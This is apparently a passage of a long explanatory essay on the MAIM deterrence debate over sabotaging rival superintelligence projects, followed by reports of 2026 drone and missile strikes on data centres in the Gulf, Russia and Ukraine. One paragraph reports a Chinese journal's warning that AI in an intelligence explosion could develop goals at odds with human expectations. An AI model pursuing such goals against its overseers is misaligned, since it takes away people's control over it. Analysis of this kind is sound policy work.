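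The events of 2026 mostly support Arnold. With Anthropic's cooperation, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. A foreign agency could steal all of this evidence and still not know how close Anthropic was to a recursion.

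Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so METR could not publish it. The company said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is Arnold's point about spying, from the perspective of the developer protecting the information.

More voluntary disclosure could help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. The figures on AI research and compute would be useful for detecting a recursion. A suspicious government would be unlikely to trust a rival country's company, but Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators check the figures.

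### Where to draw the line

Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear threshold. AI research can become more automated by a few percent every month, without a distinct event like a nuclear explosion. A state can therefore advance in steps so small that none of them justifies an attack, which Wildeford and Delaney, as well as MIRI, call the salami-slicing problem.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion as a threshold and picture it as a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help. They add that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives a similar example from Europe, where Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO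 country shot it down, and is probably more careful as a result.

Those examples show that a vague threat can deter the worst attacks, but they are weaker evidence that it can deter a gradual process that each side considers legitimate, such as the speed-up in AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR as finding that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Nobody could identify the day the speed-up began. A rival that waited for full automation might have little time left to act, while one that acted when the rate of progress had doubled would be attacking something that its own companies were probably doing too.

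A numerical limit would be easier to state. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each company hold back at agreed values of pretraining loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go further. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). But he pointed out that the measure leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could stay within the limit and still build a much better automated researcher. A foreign government would also have to get the figure from the company, an inspector or a spy.

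MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of compute in data centres. Outsiders can observe both far more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. But such a limit would also hold back a great deal of harmless and useful AI.

### What a delay is worth

Wildeford and Delaney argue that sabotage would only slow a determined state, because it could rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere. MIRI agrees, noting that developers can return to an earlier checkpoint after an attack on a training run, and that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's analysis, had also taken part in war games in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed both sides but didn't stop either. He admits that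 this is a small sample, and the results of a game depend partly on what its designers think sabotage can do.

In an earlier RAND critique, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr questioned why the threat would make any state stop. They argued that a state would lose its project whether it gave it up or carried on and was attacked, so it might as well carry on. This seems a little too strong, because a state that stops keeps its data centres and can use them for other things.

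Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if it never stops a determined rival. The rival would have to divert money and effort from research to protection. If the threats focused on recursion, it might choose safer methods. If it continued anyway, everyone else would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja want only to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify, so a series of delays could count as success.

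Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the classic test of whether a delay achieves anything. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built reactor near Baghdad before it started operating. Israel feared Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. France never rebuilt it, so the raid did stop Iraq from getting plutonium that way.

Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Its defenders point out that Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, argues that Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapon before 1981, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to commit to a secret and much larger programme. That programme relied on enriching uranium, and foreign intelligence agencies missed most of it. Inspectors uncovered its full extent only after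 the 1991 Gulf War.

The argument depends on what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone, which nobody can observe. French technicians and international inspectors had access to Osirak, so diverting its plutonium might have been difficult. But Saddam might eventually have started a secret programme anyway. In terms of the model above, the raid had a q of 1 against the reactor, and then p fell sharply for Iraq's later nuclear work. A government that lost a large training site to a missile would have the same incentive to hide the replacement.

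Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to hold back Iran's nuclear programme by force, but the comparison has become less convincing. More than a year later, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) judged that American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and pressure Iran into negotiating away the programme had not yet succeeded. Iran was also a far weaker opponent than China or the United States would be.

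A delay could matter more in AI than in these cases because AI advances so quickly. Losing six months could erase a lead, but would have made little difference to Iraq. However, an AI developer could recover from an attack faster than a country that has lost a reactor, which takes years to build. Bombing a data centre leaves the algorithms intact, along with any copy of the weights stored elsewhere, so the developer can resume as soon as it finds enough chips.

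### The risk of war

Unlike Iraq, China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war, and if American leaders expected this, the threat of sabotage would not deter them.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that either country could carry out the threat by ordinary means, since it would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. They also fear that the two sides would watch each other so anxiously that they would end up in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked might be able to block the attack, so all states would feel pressure to move early.

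Hendrycks and Khoja consider most of this an objection to racing for superintelligence. They argue that frightened governments would think about attacking with or without a theory of deterrence, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it saw no other way to stop a rival. An agreed escalation ladder would at least give them something to try first. They also expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and note that the idea of MAD would have seemed absurd in 1930.

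They are probably right that the fear comes from the race, but preparing for sabotage may not reduce the danger. Preparation means putting malicious software into a rival's data centres and power grid ahead of time, and the rival might discover it and reasonably conclude that an attack was coming.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the best case for preferring deterrence to a race. In a race, each country speeds up its own work to get ahead, and both take more risks. Under mutual deterrence, each slows the other down and has to accept a slowdown itself, which leaves more time to make the technology safe. But the paper also argues that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if better surveillance and security made covert sabotage impossible, because the only threat left would be a missile strike. AI companies are under pressure to improve their security for other reasons, so the options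 short of a missile strike may gradually disappear.

Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States rejects MAIM, promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortifies its data centres and hides its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed thresholds.

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. He multiplies the three to get about 25%, which he presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But by his own definitions the first two steps are enough for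 a six-month delay, so that chance would be 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. These are one person's judgements, but they suggest that sabotage without a settlement is also a serious possibility.

Some at RAND would rather make attacks pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and that each disperse and protect its own systems. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. A country worried enough to consider sabotage might also see its rival's new defences as preparation for a rush to build superintelligence.

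### Are there still big targets to hit?

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. The supply of advanced chips is also so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Wildeford and Delaney had already objected that a government might spread the work across many sites or build a fortified one.

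Kaplan's December 2026 article weakens the assumption that the biggest training runs produce the best models. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates had typically been too high.

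The chips Meta used for Llama 3 each perform about 400 trillion useful operations a second in training. At that speed, 29,000 of them would take about 100 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts with cooling, a small fraction of the gigawatt that the largest AI sites use, and newer chips would need less. An analyst who watched only the largest sites could miss the run. A developer using 100,000 chips would finish in about a month, which would leave a rival little time to notice the run, decide what to do and attack.

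Distance between data centres is also less of an obstacle to training than it was. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centres, so destroying one building might not end a run like that. But Google owned all the sites, had good connections between them, and already had enormous amounts of hardware. A secret project linking many small sites over ordinary networks would have a much harder time. Delaney adds that moving AI underground or dispersing it would take time and money, which would itself cause delay.

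A company with a smaller training run would still need many chips. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it for the many experiments that produce better algorithms, and a recursion would also need it to run thousands of AI researchers. An attacker who destroyed a large share of a company's chips would slow all of this down, even if the remaining chips were enough for the final training run. But a company can spread experiments and the running of models over many cities more easily than a single training run, so the attacker would have to hit more places.

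This makes physical sabotage more like bombing an industry than destroying a single reactor, as at Osirak. It also complicates MIRI's proposal to limit concentrations of compute, because a limit that is safe today becomes too high once a developer can do the same with fewer chips. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states which value stability could agree to keep their compute centralised even when they no longer have to. Each would give up a good defence and would need a way to check that the others had done the same.

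### What governments have done

No government appears to have publicly endorsed MAIM or rejected it by name. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do, but Mazarr writes that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and don't expect a sudden strategic defeat. Delaney notes that influential people in China also seem more doubtful than influential Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If so, China might not feel threatened enough to attack, or might realise the danger too late.

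In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan, quoted by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for a slowdown, though, and it may represent only the journal's view. It is also about losing control of AI, which is just one of the two fears behind MAIM.

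Meanwhile, after President Trump visited China in May 2026, the US and China agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes it as a chance to end a two-year freeze in direct contact on AI safety. In November, after meeting Xi again, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and the US Treasury secretary said both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's published record of the meeting adds few details.

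Supporters of MAIM could see these talks as the cooperation they expect deterrence to produce, but no threat of sabotage is known to have prompted the talks. Countries also have reasons to hold back besides the threat of sabotage. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country.

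However, companies in both countries are openly working towards what Hendrycks and Khoja proposed as a threshold. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. Neither government has publicly threatened to sabotage the other's companies over this work.

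## The 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Iran is the first country known to have bombed a commercial cloud provider. After the United States and Israel began attacking it on 28 February 2026, Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces, and before sunrise on 1 March its drones hit data centres belonging to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, unlike the attackers considered in the debate over MAIM, which is mostly about China and the United States.

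### The attacks of 1 March

Shahed drones directly hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A third, in Bahrain, was damaged by a drone strike close by, according to AWS, or by debris from a nearby strike, according to RUSI. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out what it did for the American military, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. A near miss doesn't show what the drone was aimed at, and Iran also attacked an American naval base in Bahrain during the war. *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*, a Georgia Tech article by a doctoral candidate in international security, leaves open whether Iran targeted the Bahrain site deliberately.

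The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, according to an AWS statement quoted in *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). In some cases the water used to fight fires did further damage.

Three large Emirati banks reported outages: Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank. So did the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, the data company Snowflake, and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) adds that many of the affected companies did little business in the Middle East and hadn't realised that their software was running there. Still, the disruption was local compared with earlier AWS software failures, which interrupted services around the world.

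### Why redundancy failed

Each AWS region has at least three availability zones, all within 100 kilometres of each other, and customers who want protection run their software in more than one zone.

This works well as long as the zones fail independently. Suppose each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given period. The chance that at least two fail is then

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

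or about 3 in 10,000.

A planned attack removes that independence. Suppose the only danger is a 1% chance of war, in which the enemy sends drones at all three zones and has a 70% chance of disabling each. Any single zone is slightly safer than before, with a 0.7% chance of failing. But if war comes, the enemy has a 78% chance of disabling at least two zones, so the overall chance of losing two or more is about 0.8%, or 26 times the figure in the first example. Spacing the zones a little further apart wouldn't help much, since a Shahed covers 100 kilometres in just over half an hour.

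In the UAE, the strikes impaired two of the region's three zones. If one of three equally busy zones fails, each of the other two has to do 50% more work, which it can do if it was using no more than two-thirds of its capacity. If two fail, the last zone has to do three times its usual work, and few providers leave that much capacity idle.

Many databases keep a copy in each zone and, to keep the copies consistent, accept a change only when most of them have recorded it. If two of three zones fail, the remaining copy isn't a majority, so a bank's system may reject new payments even though that copy is undamaged.

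The March attack in Bahrain impaired only one zone, and the others could in principle keep running. A second zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline, as Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*.

Customers with a working copy in another country could switch to it, but some weren't allowed to keep one. Abuwasel explains that governments increasingly require certain public-sector data to stay within their borders, and contractors have to follow the same rule to bid for government work. AWS had only one region in each of the two countries, so customers bound by such a rule had no second AWS region to use. DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* reports that AWS publications suggest Bahrain had moved about 85% of its government data into the Bahrain region since 2019.

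### The later attacks

Iran attacked the Bahrain region again in the spring, but sources give different dates. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, mentions further damage in March and April. Georgia Tech cites a Financial Times report of a drone strike on 1 April. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a reprint of a CNN article, dates the initial attack in Bahrain to 30 April. That date conflicts with AWS's account of damage there in March, and would put the attack after the ceasefire that Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) had already described on 9 April.

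In July President Trump declared the ceasefire over. On 21 July Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) announced that it had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify the claim (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). However, CNN reported a missile attack as fact, and satellite images showed extensive damage to the site.

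The July attack probably interrupted few services, because the region had been offline since April. It may have destroyed equipment that AWS still hoped to recover, but the public record doesn't show which attack did the lasting damage.

| Date (2026) | Place | Reported attack | How well established |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | UAE | Drones hit two AWS data centres | AWS confirmed it |
| 1 March | Bahrain | Drone strike near an AWS data centre | AWS confirmed the damage; the intended target is disputed |
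| 11 March | Tehran | Missile hit a Bank Sepah data centre | Press report; attacker not confirmed |
| 1 April | Bahrain | Drone hit an AWS data centre | Press report; other dates also in circulation |
| 2 April | Dubai | Attack on an Oracle data centre | Iranian claim |
| 21 July | Bahrain | Cruise missiles hit an AWS site | Iranian claim; CNN also reports an attack |

Iran also claimed to have targeted Microsoft, which denied any hits or outages. Besides the damage to Amazon, SMEX reports damage to a UAE facility run by the British operator Pure DC.

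### Iran's reasons and its lists of targets

The IRGC justified the March strikes by saying that the data centres supported American military and intelligence networks. Iranian state media pointed out that the US military was using Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

Iran gave two reasons for the July attack. It repeated its claim that Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. It also called the attack a response to American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The two reasons are compatible, but the second would also apply to an attack on almost any expensive American property.

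Iran's lists of targets were similarly broad. On 11 March the news agency Tasnim, which is close to the IRGC, published a list of about 30 sites in Israel and the Gulf linked to companies such as Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, calling them "enemy technology infrastructure". Later that month the IRGC named 17 American companies and G42, an Emirati AI company, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article. A list that Georgia Tech quotes from Iranian state media includes HP, Dell, Intel and Cisco, which are better known for computers, chips and network equipment than for running military clouds. That list looks more like a selection of famous American technology companies than a record of what the US military was using.

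In early April Iran threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle and other American partners. The cluster is the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus. Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The location, near an air base that hosts American troops, was not public. Two people familiar with the project later confirmed that the map was correct, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

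Of all Iran's threats, the one against Stargate UAE came closest to an attack on future AI, because the unfinished cluster could not support the American bombing campaign. But Iran has no leading AI company whose position it might be protecting, and it had a simpler reason to threaten the campus. Stargate UAE is central to the UAE's plan to make its economy less dependent on oil, and to its partnership with Washington.

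### Data centres in Tehran

Iran's opponents seem to have attacked data centres too. On 11 March a missile hit a Tehran data centre belonging to Bank Sepah, a state-owned bank, according to a Jerusalem Post report that Georgia Tech cites. American or Israeli forces apparently fired the missile. SMEX, relying on civil society reports, says the United States and Israel struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the IRGC. CNN mentions only one strike, which it describes as an American response to Iran's attacks.

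Much less is publicly known about these strikes than about the ones on AWS. Amazon posts the status of its services online, but nobody has published a comparable account of what the Tehran sites did or what their users lost. Al Jazeera reports that Iran described its attacks on Gulf data centres and American businesses as a response to American attacks on civilian sites in Iran. Each side could therefore present its attacks as retaliation, and the public evidence is too limited to show who first decided that data centres were fair targets.

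### The threat to undersea cables

In October 2026 Iran extended its threats to the cables that connect the region's data centres to the rest of the world. Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, warned that cables, data centres and AI facilities could all become targets if the war resumed. On 21 October a senior IRGC official named seven internet cables under the Strait of Hormuz. Two Iranian security officials then told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans to hit the cables, and one said it would also try to prevent repairs, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). Iran International's *IRGC-linked media hints at threat to Persian Gulf undersea internet cables* (2026) reports that Tasnim had published a map of the cables in April.

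If Iran cut the Hormuz cables, most of the world would see little effect. Alan Mauldin of the research company TeleGeography told Reuters that less than 1% of international bandwidth passes through the strait. The effect would be greater in the Arab Gulf states, which rely on sea cables much more than Iran does. The damage would depend on how much traffic operators could move to land cables.

The Red Sea matters more. Mauldin estimates that it carries about 3% of global international demand and 10% of traffic between regions. Al Jazeera says it carries nearly a fifth of global internet traffic, but doesn't name a source. It also cites a TeleGeography estimate that more than 90% of capacity between Europe and Asia runs under the Red Sea, which is compatible with Mauldin's figures because Europe to Asia is only one of many routes. Iran has not publicly threatened the Red Sea cables, but its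 Houthi allies in Yemen captured territory along that coast in September.

Cable cuts would make a strike on a data centre worse, because customers need the cables to move their work elsewhere. Copying one petabyte over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about nine days, even without interruptions. A company that starts copying after the first strike may not finish before somebody cuts the cable or hits a second zone.

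### What the attacks achieved

There is no public evidence that the strikes harmed American military operations. DefenseScoop asked AWS whether the damaged sites held any American military or government work, and the company didn't answer directly. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps classified and sensitive government work in the United States, though contractors' data might have been in the Gulf. According to researchers at the legal site Just Security, cited by Georgia Tech, American rules require cloud providers to store military data in the United States or on military bases unless they have special authorisation.

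This makes serious military damage unlikely, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects. American forces in the Gulf also deal with local banks, suppliers and contractors, any of which may have used the affected regions. The Pentagon would have little reason to publicise such problems.

The economic effects are easier to see, and they fell mainly on the Gulf states and their residents. Amazon suffered little. Its share price rose about 3% after the March attack, and Abuwasel reports that analysts expected customers to start paying for copies in several regions. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that AWS still earned $42.2 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with one Gulf region offline and the other badly damaged.

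Several analysts think the strikes were meant to apply economic pressure. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by The Express Tribune, said that Iran wanted to increase the harm to the United States and the Gulf states until they ended their operations. A ceasefire followed in April and an American-Iranian memorandum in June, but it is hard to show that the strikes helped bring these about. Iran had also closed the Strait of Hormuz and attacked refineries and oil exports, which probably put far more pressure on its neighbours than the failure of some banking apps.

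Soliman (2026), writing for the Middle East Institute in Washington, thinks the strikes failed. In his view, Iran chose the data centres to make investors hesitate about AI in the Gulf, but the region's advantages hadn't changed. He wrote this in May, before the July attack and before AWS gave up on some of the data.

### Did warfare change?

Winter-Levy called the strikes "a harbinger of what's to come" and expects such attacks to spread beyond the Middle East. The Lowy Institute argues that AI depends on a few concentrated facilities, which enemies can identify, locate and strike. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, suggests that as armies rely more on drones and robots, even local wars could spread across a region or the world, because each side will want to hit the distant command and data centres that control the other's machines.

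Georgia Tech's article takes the opposite view, that attacks on data centres add a new kind of target but do not change the nature of war. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain. Most did not get through. The rest hit targets that included airports and hotels, and only four, by the article's count, hit data centres. Data centres are large and fairly fragile, and they have no air defences of their own, so Iran may have hit them simply because they were easy targets.

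Privately owned infrastructure was attacked in earlier wars too. During the Spanish-American War of 1898, the US Navy cut a British company's telegraph cables to disrupt Spanish military messages. A tribunal ruled in 1923 that the United States owed the company no compensation.

The sceptical view fits the evidence from the Gulf strikes better than Kallenborn's prediction does. There is no case there of an army faltering because it lost a data centre. But the prediction concerns forces that depend more heavily on remote computing than today's do, so the lack of a case in 2026 doesn't refute it.

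The effects of the strikes spread further than those of an attack on a hotel would have. Damage to two sites in one country interrupted banks, taxis and payments at the same time, along with companies that had little connection to the country. Unlike damage to a building, some of the damage was also irreversible.

### The data that AWS could not restore

On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in its Bahrain region, or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. It promised to replace the damaged equipment in the UAE and to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

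The Bahrain loss is the more troubling one for other cloud customers. AWS said the damage there exceeded what even its multi-zone services could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). A customer who followed the usual advice and kept copies in more than one zone could therefore still have lost all their data.

AWS said that most customers had restarted in other regions, either from backups or by copying data that was still accessible. It did not say how many had failed to restart or what they had lost. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* points out that customers may now want a promise that this won't happen again, which neither AWS nor its competitors in the region can reasonably give.

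### Who pays

Ordinary property and business interruption policies often exclude acts of war, so many victims may have had no cover. Separate war insurance exists, but CNN reported in August that the cost of insuring data centres was rising sharply and that some insurers were unwilling to cover certain risks. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh said that some clients were reconsidering whether to go ahead with their projects.

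Abuwasel thinks cloud companies may also have to refund their customers. In 2017 Dubai's courts ruled against an aviation company that had cancelled a charter flight when Saudi Arabia closed its airspace during the war in Yemen. The courts held that the company had promised a result, and that it could have foreseen a disruption because a regional war was already under way when it signed the contract. This reasoning would apply most clearly to cloud contracts signed after February 2026. If a contract was signed in 2023, for example, the provider could argue that an Iranian attack on its buildings was much harder to foresee then.

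### Changed plans in the Gulf

The UAE originally planned to build its AI campus, with five gigawatts of data centres, on a single site of 26 square kilometres. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that the government was revising this plan, and four of them said the project would now probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were also considering air defences and underground construction. Reuters could not establish how close they were to a final plan, or what the changes would cost.

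G42 said that work was progressing as planned, with the details under continuous review, and OpenAI also reported good progress. These statements conflict with the Reuters report less than they seem to, because the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is to stay where it is, with some added protection, even though Iran has already located it. Its first 200 megawatts were due to start up before the end of 2026.

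Spreading the rest across more sites will probably have little effect on inference. It makes training harder, though the UAE is small enough for fast private connections between sites. Each extra site also needs its own power, cooling and guards.

Pure DC paused all its investments in the region after the damage to its facility. Meta paused work on an undersea cable that would have run through the Gulf, according to Semafor's *Iran targets Gulf’s tech infrastructure* (2026). In June, however, speakers at a forum insisted that major companies "aren't going to walk away", according to Combs's *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (2026) in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper.

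Microsoft plans to invest more than $400 million in undersea and land connections across the Middle East by 2030, which suggests that it expects to stay in the region and wants more ways to route data around damage.

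## Russia and Ukraine strike each other's data centres

Between 23 September and 18 October 2026, Russia and Ukraine hit at least 11 of each other's data centres, more than Iran is known to have hit in the Gulf in five months. Russia began by attacking internet companies in Kyiv. Ukraine responded with drone strikes on five much larger sites, two of which housed the supercomputers that the Russian technology company Yandex uses to train AI.

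### Russia's campaign in Kyiv

*The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by the British charity Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), cites a Microsoft report that Ukrainian government data centres were among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles in 2022. In autumn 2026 Russia targeted commercial companies day after day.

On 23 September a Russian attack damaged data centres used by the internet providers UTELS and Pavutyna, and about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv lost their connection. On 24 September Russia destroyed a data centre that held the hosting company MiroHost's equipment. On 25 September it damaged sites belonging to the telecoms companies Datagroup and Cosmonova, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026).

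*Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that at least six Ukrainian data centres have been damaged. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, said about ten were damaged in Kyiv in September alone, Pervak reported for Radio Svoboda.

Some companies had prepared well. Datagroup kept all its services running from backup sites. Cosmonova's data survived because it kept copies elsewhere, but its data centre had to shut down, which interrupted several television channels. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) dates that strike to 26 September, a day later than The New Voice of Ukraine does.

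Datagroup's and Cosmonova's data centres were both in office buildings, so attacks on them endangered people who had nothing to do with computing. On 27 September Russia hit a Kyiv data centre twice in one morning. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the strikes injured three people, two of them children, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children* (2026). A day later a drone set fire to a National Academy of Sciences building, killing one person and injuring three. The telecoms company Ukrtelecom has an office nearby, but it isn't clear what Russia meant to hit. Russia was bombarding Kyiv daily, and no public count separates the victims of strikes on data centres from the rest.

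Russia's defence ministry acknowledged the campaign and said that the data centres processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. According to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026), the ministry also claimed to have cut off internet services used by Ukrainian soldiers and forced them into a "digital detox". It posted a picture of a drone on social media with the same phrase and the comment "Mandatory!"

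The ministry made similar claims about particular companies. It described De Novo as one of the main points where the Ukrainian army exchanged internet traffic (Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026)). It also named the data centre Parkovy (Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Two Data Centers in Kiev and Cargo Vessels* (2026)). Ukrainian officials said they had wiped OwenCloud because of the hacking of Parkovy in January 2024.

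Some of these companies may well have carried military traffic, since armed forces everywhere use commercial networks. But Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads the Ukrainian parliament's subcommittee on cybersecurity, said the authorities had seen no evidence of damage to military communications or government networks. He had reason to play down any damage, but Russia has published nothing to contradict him. The losses to households and television viewers are well documented.

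The Institute for the Study of War thinks the campaign was mainly economic. Russia's 2026 offensives had failed, and the institute believes the Kremlin was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine. Russia had already stepped up attacks on ports, railways and warehouses.

### Ukraine's strikes on Russia

On the night of 7 October, Ukrainian drones struck the Sasta machine-tool plant in Sasovo, a town south-east of Moscow. The plant houses a Yandex data centre, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026). Yandex, often called Russia's Google, also runs taxis, food deliveries, payments and one of the country's main cloud services.

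At first it was unclear whether Ukraine had been aiming at the data centre or at the machine-tool plant, which Britain has sanctioned since 2024 for its defence work (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). Within four days, drones had hit two more Yandex data centres, which made coincidence implausible. Zelensky acknowledged the attacks, telling reporters "We always respond in kind", and called them retaliation for Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centres.

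| Date (October 2026) | Site | Owner | Reported effect | Known AI hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sasovo | Yandex | Fire, complete shutdown | Two of Yandex's three supercomputers |
| 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | Several modules disabled | None of the three |
| 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | Complete shutdown | The third supercomputer, Galushkin |
| 14 | Balakovo | Sberbank | Attack confirmed, services normal | A supercomputer due in 2027 |
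| 18 | St Petersburg | VK, owner of the social network VKontakte | Damage not disclosed | Not known |

Kaluga is by far the largest of the three Yandex sites. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* gives its size as 63 megawatts and 1.4 million square feet (130,000 square metres). Yandex had called the site its most powerful data centre in Russia, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026). Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026) reported that Yandex's shares fell about 4% after the news.

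Ukrainian drones later also attacked a data centre of Russia's finance ministry that reportedly holds tax databases (Tom's Hardware, *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center*).

### Was Ukraine trying to hold back Russian AI?

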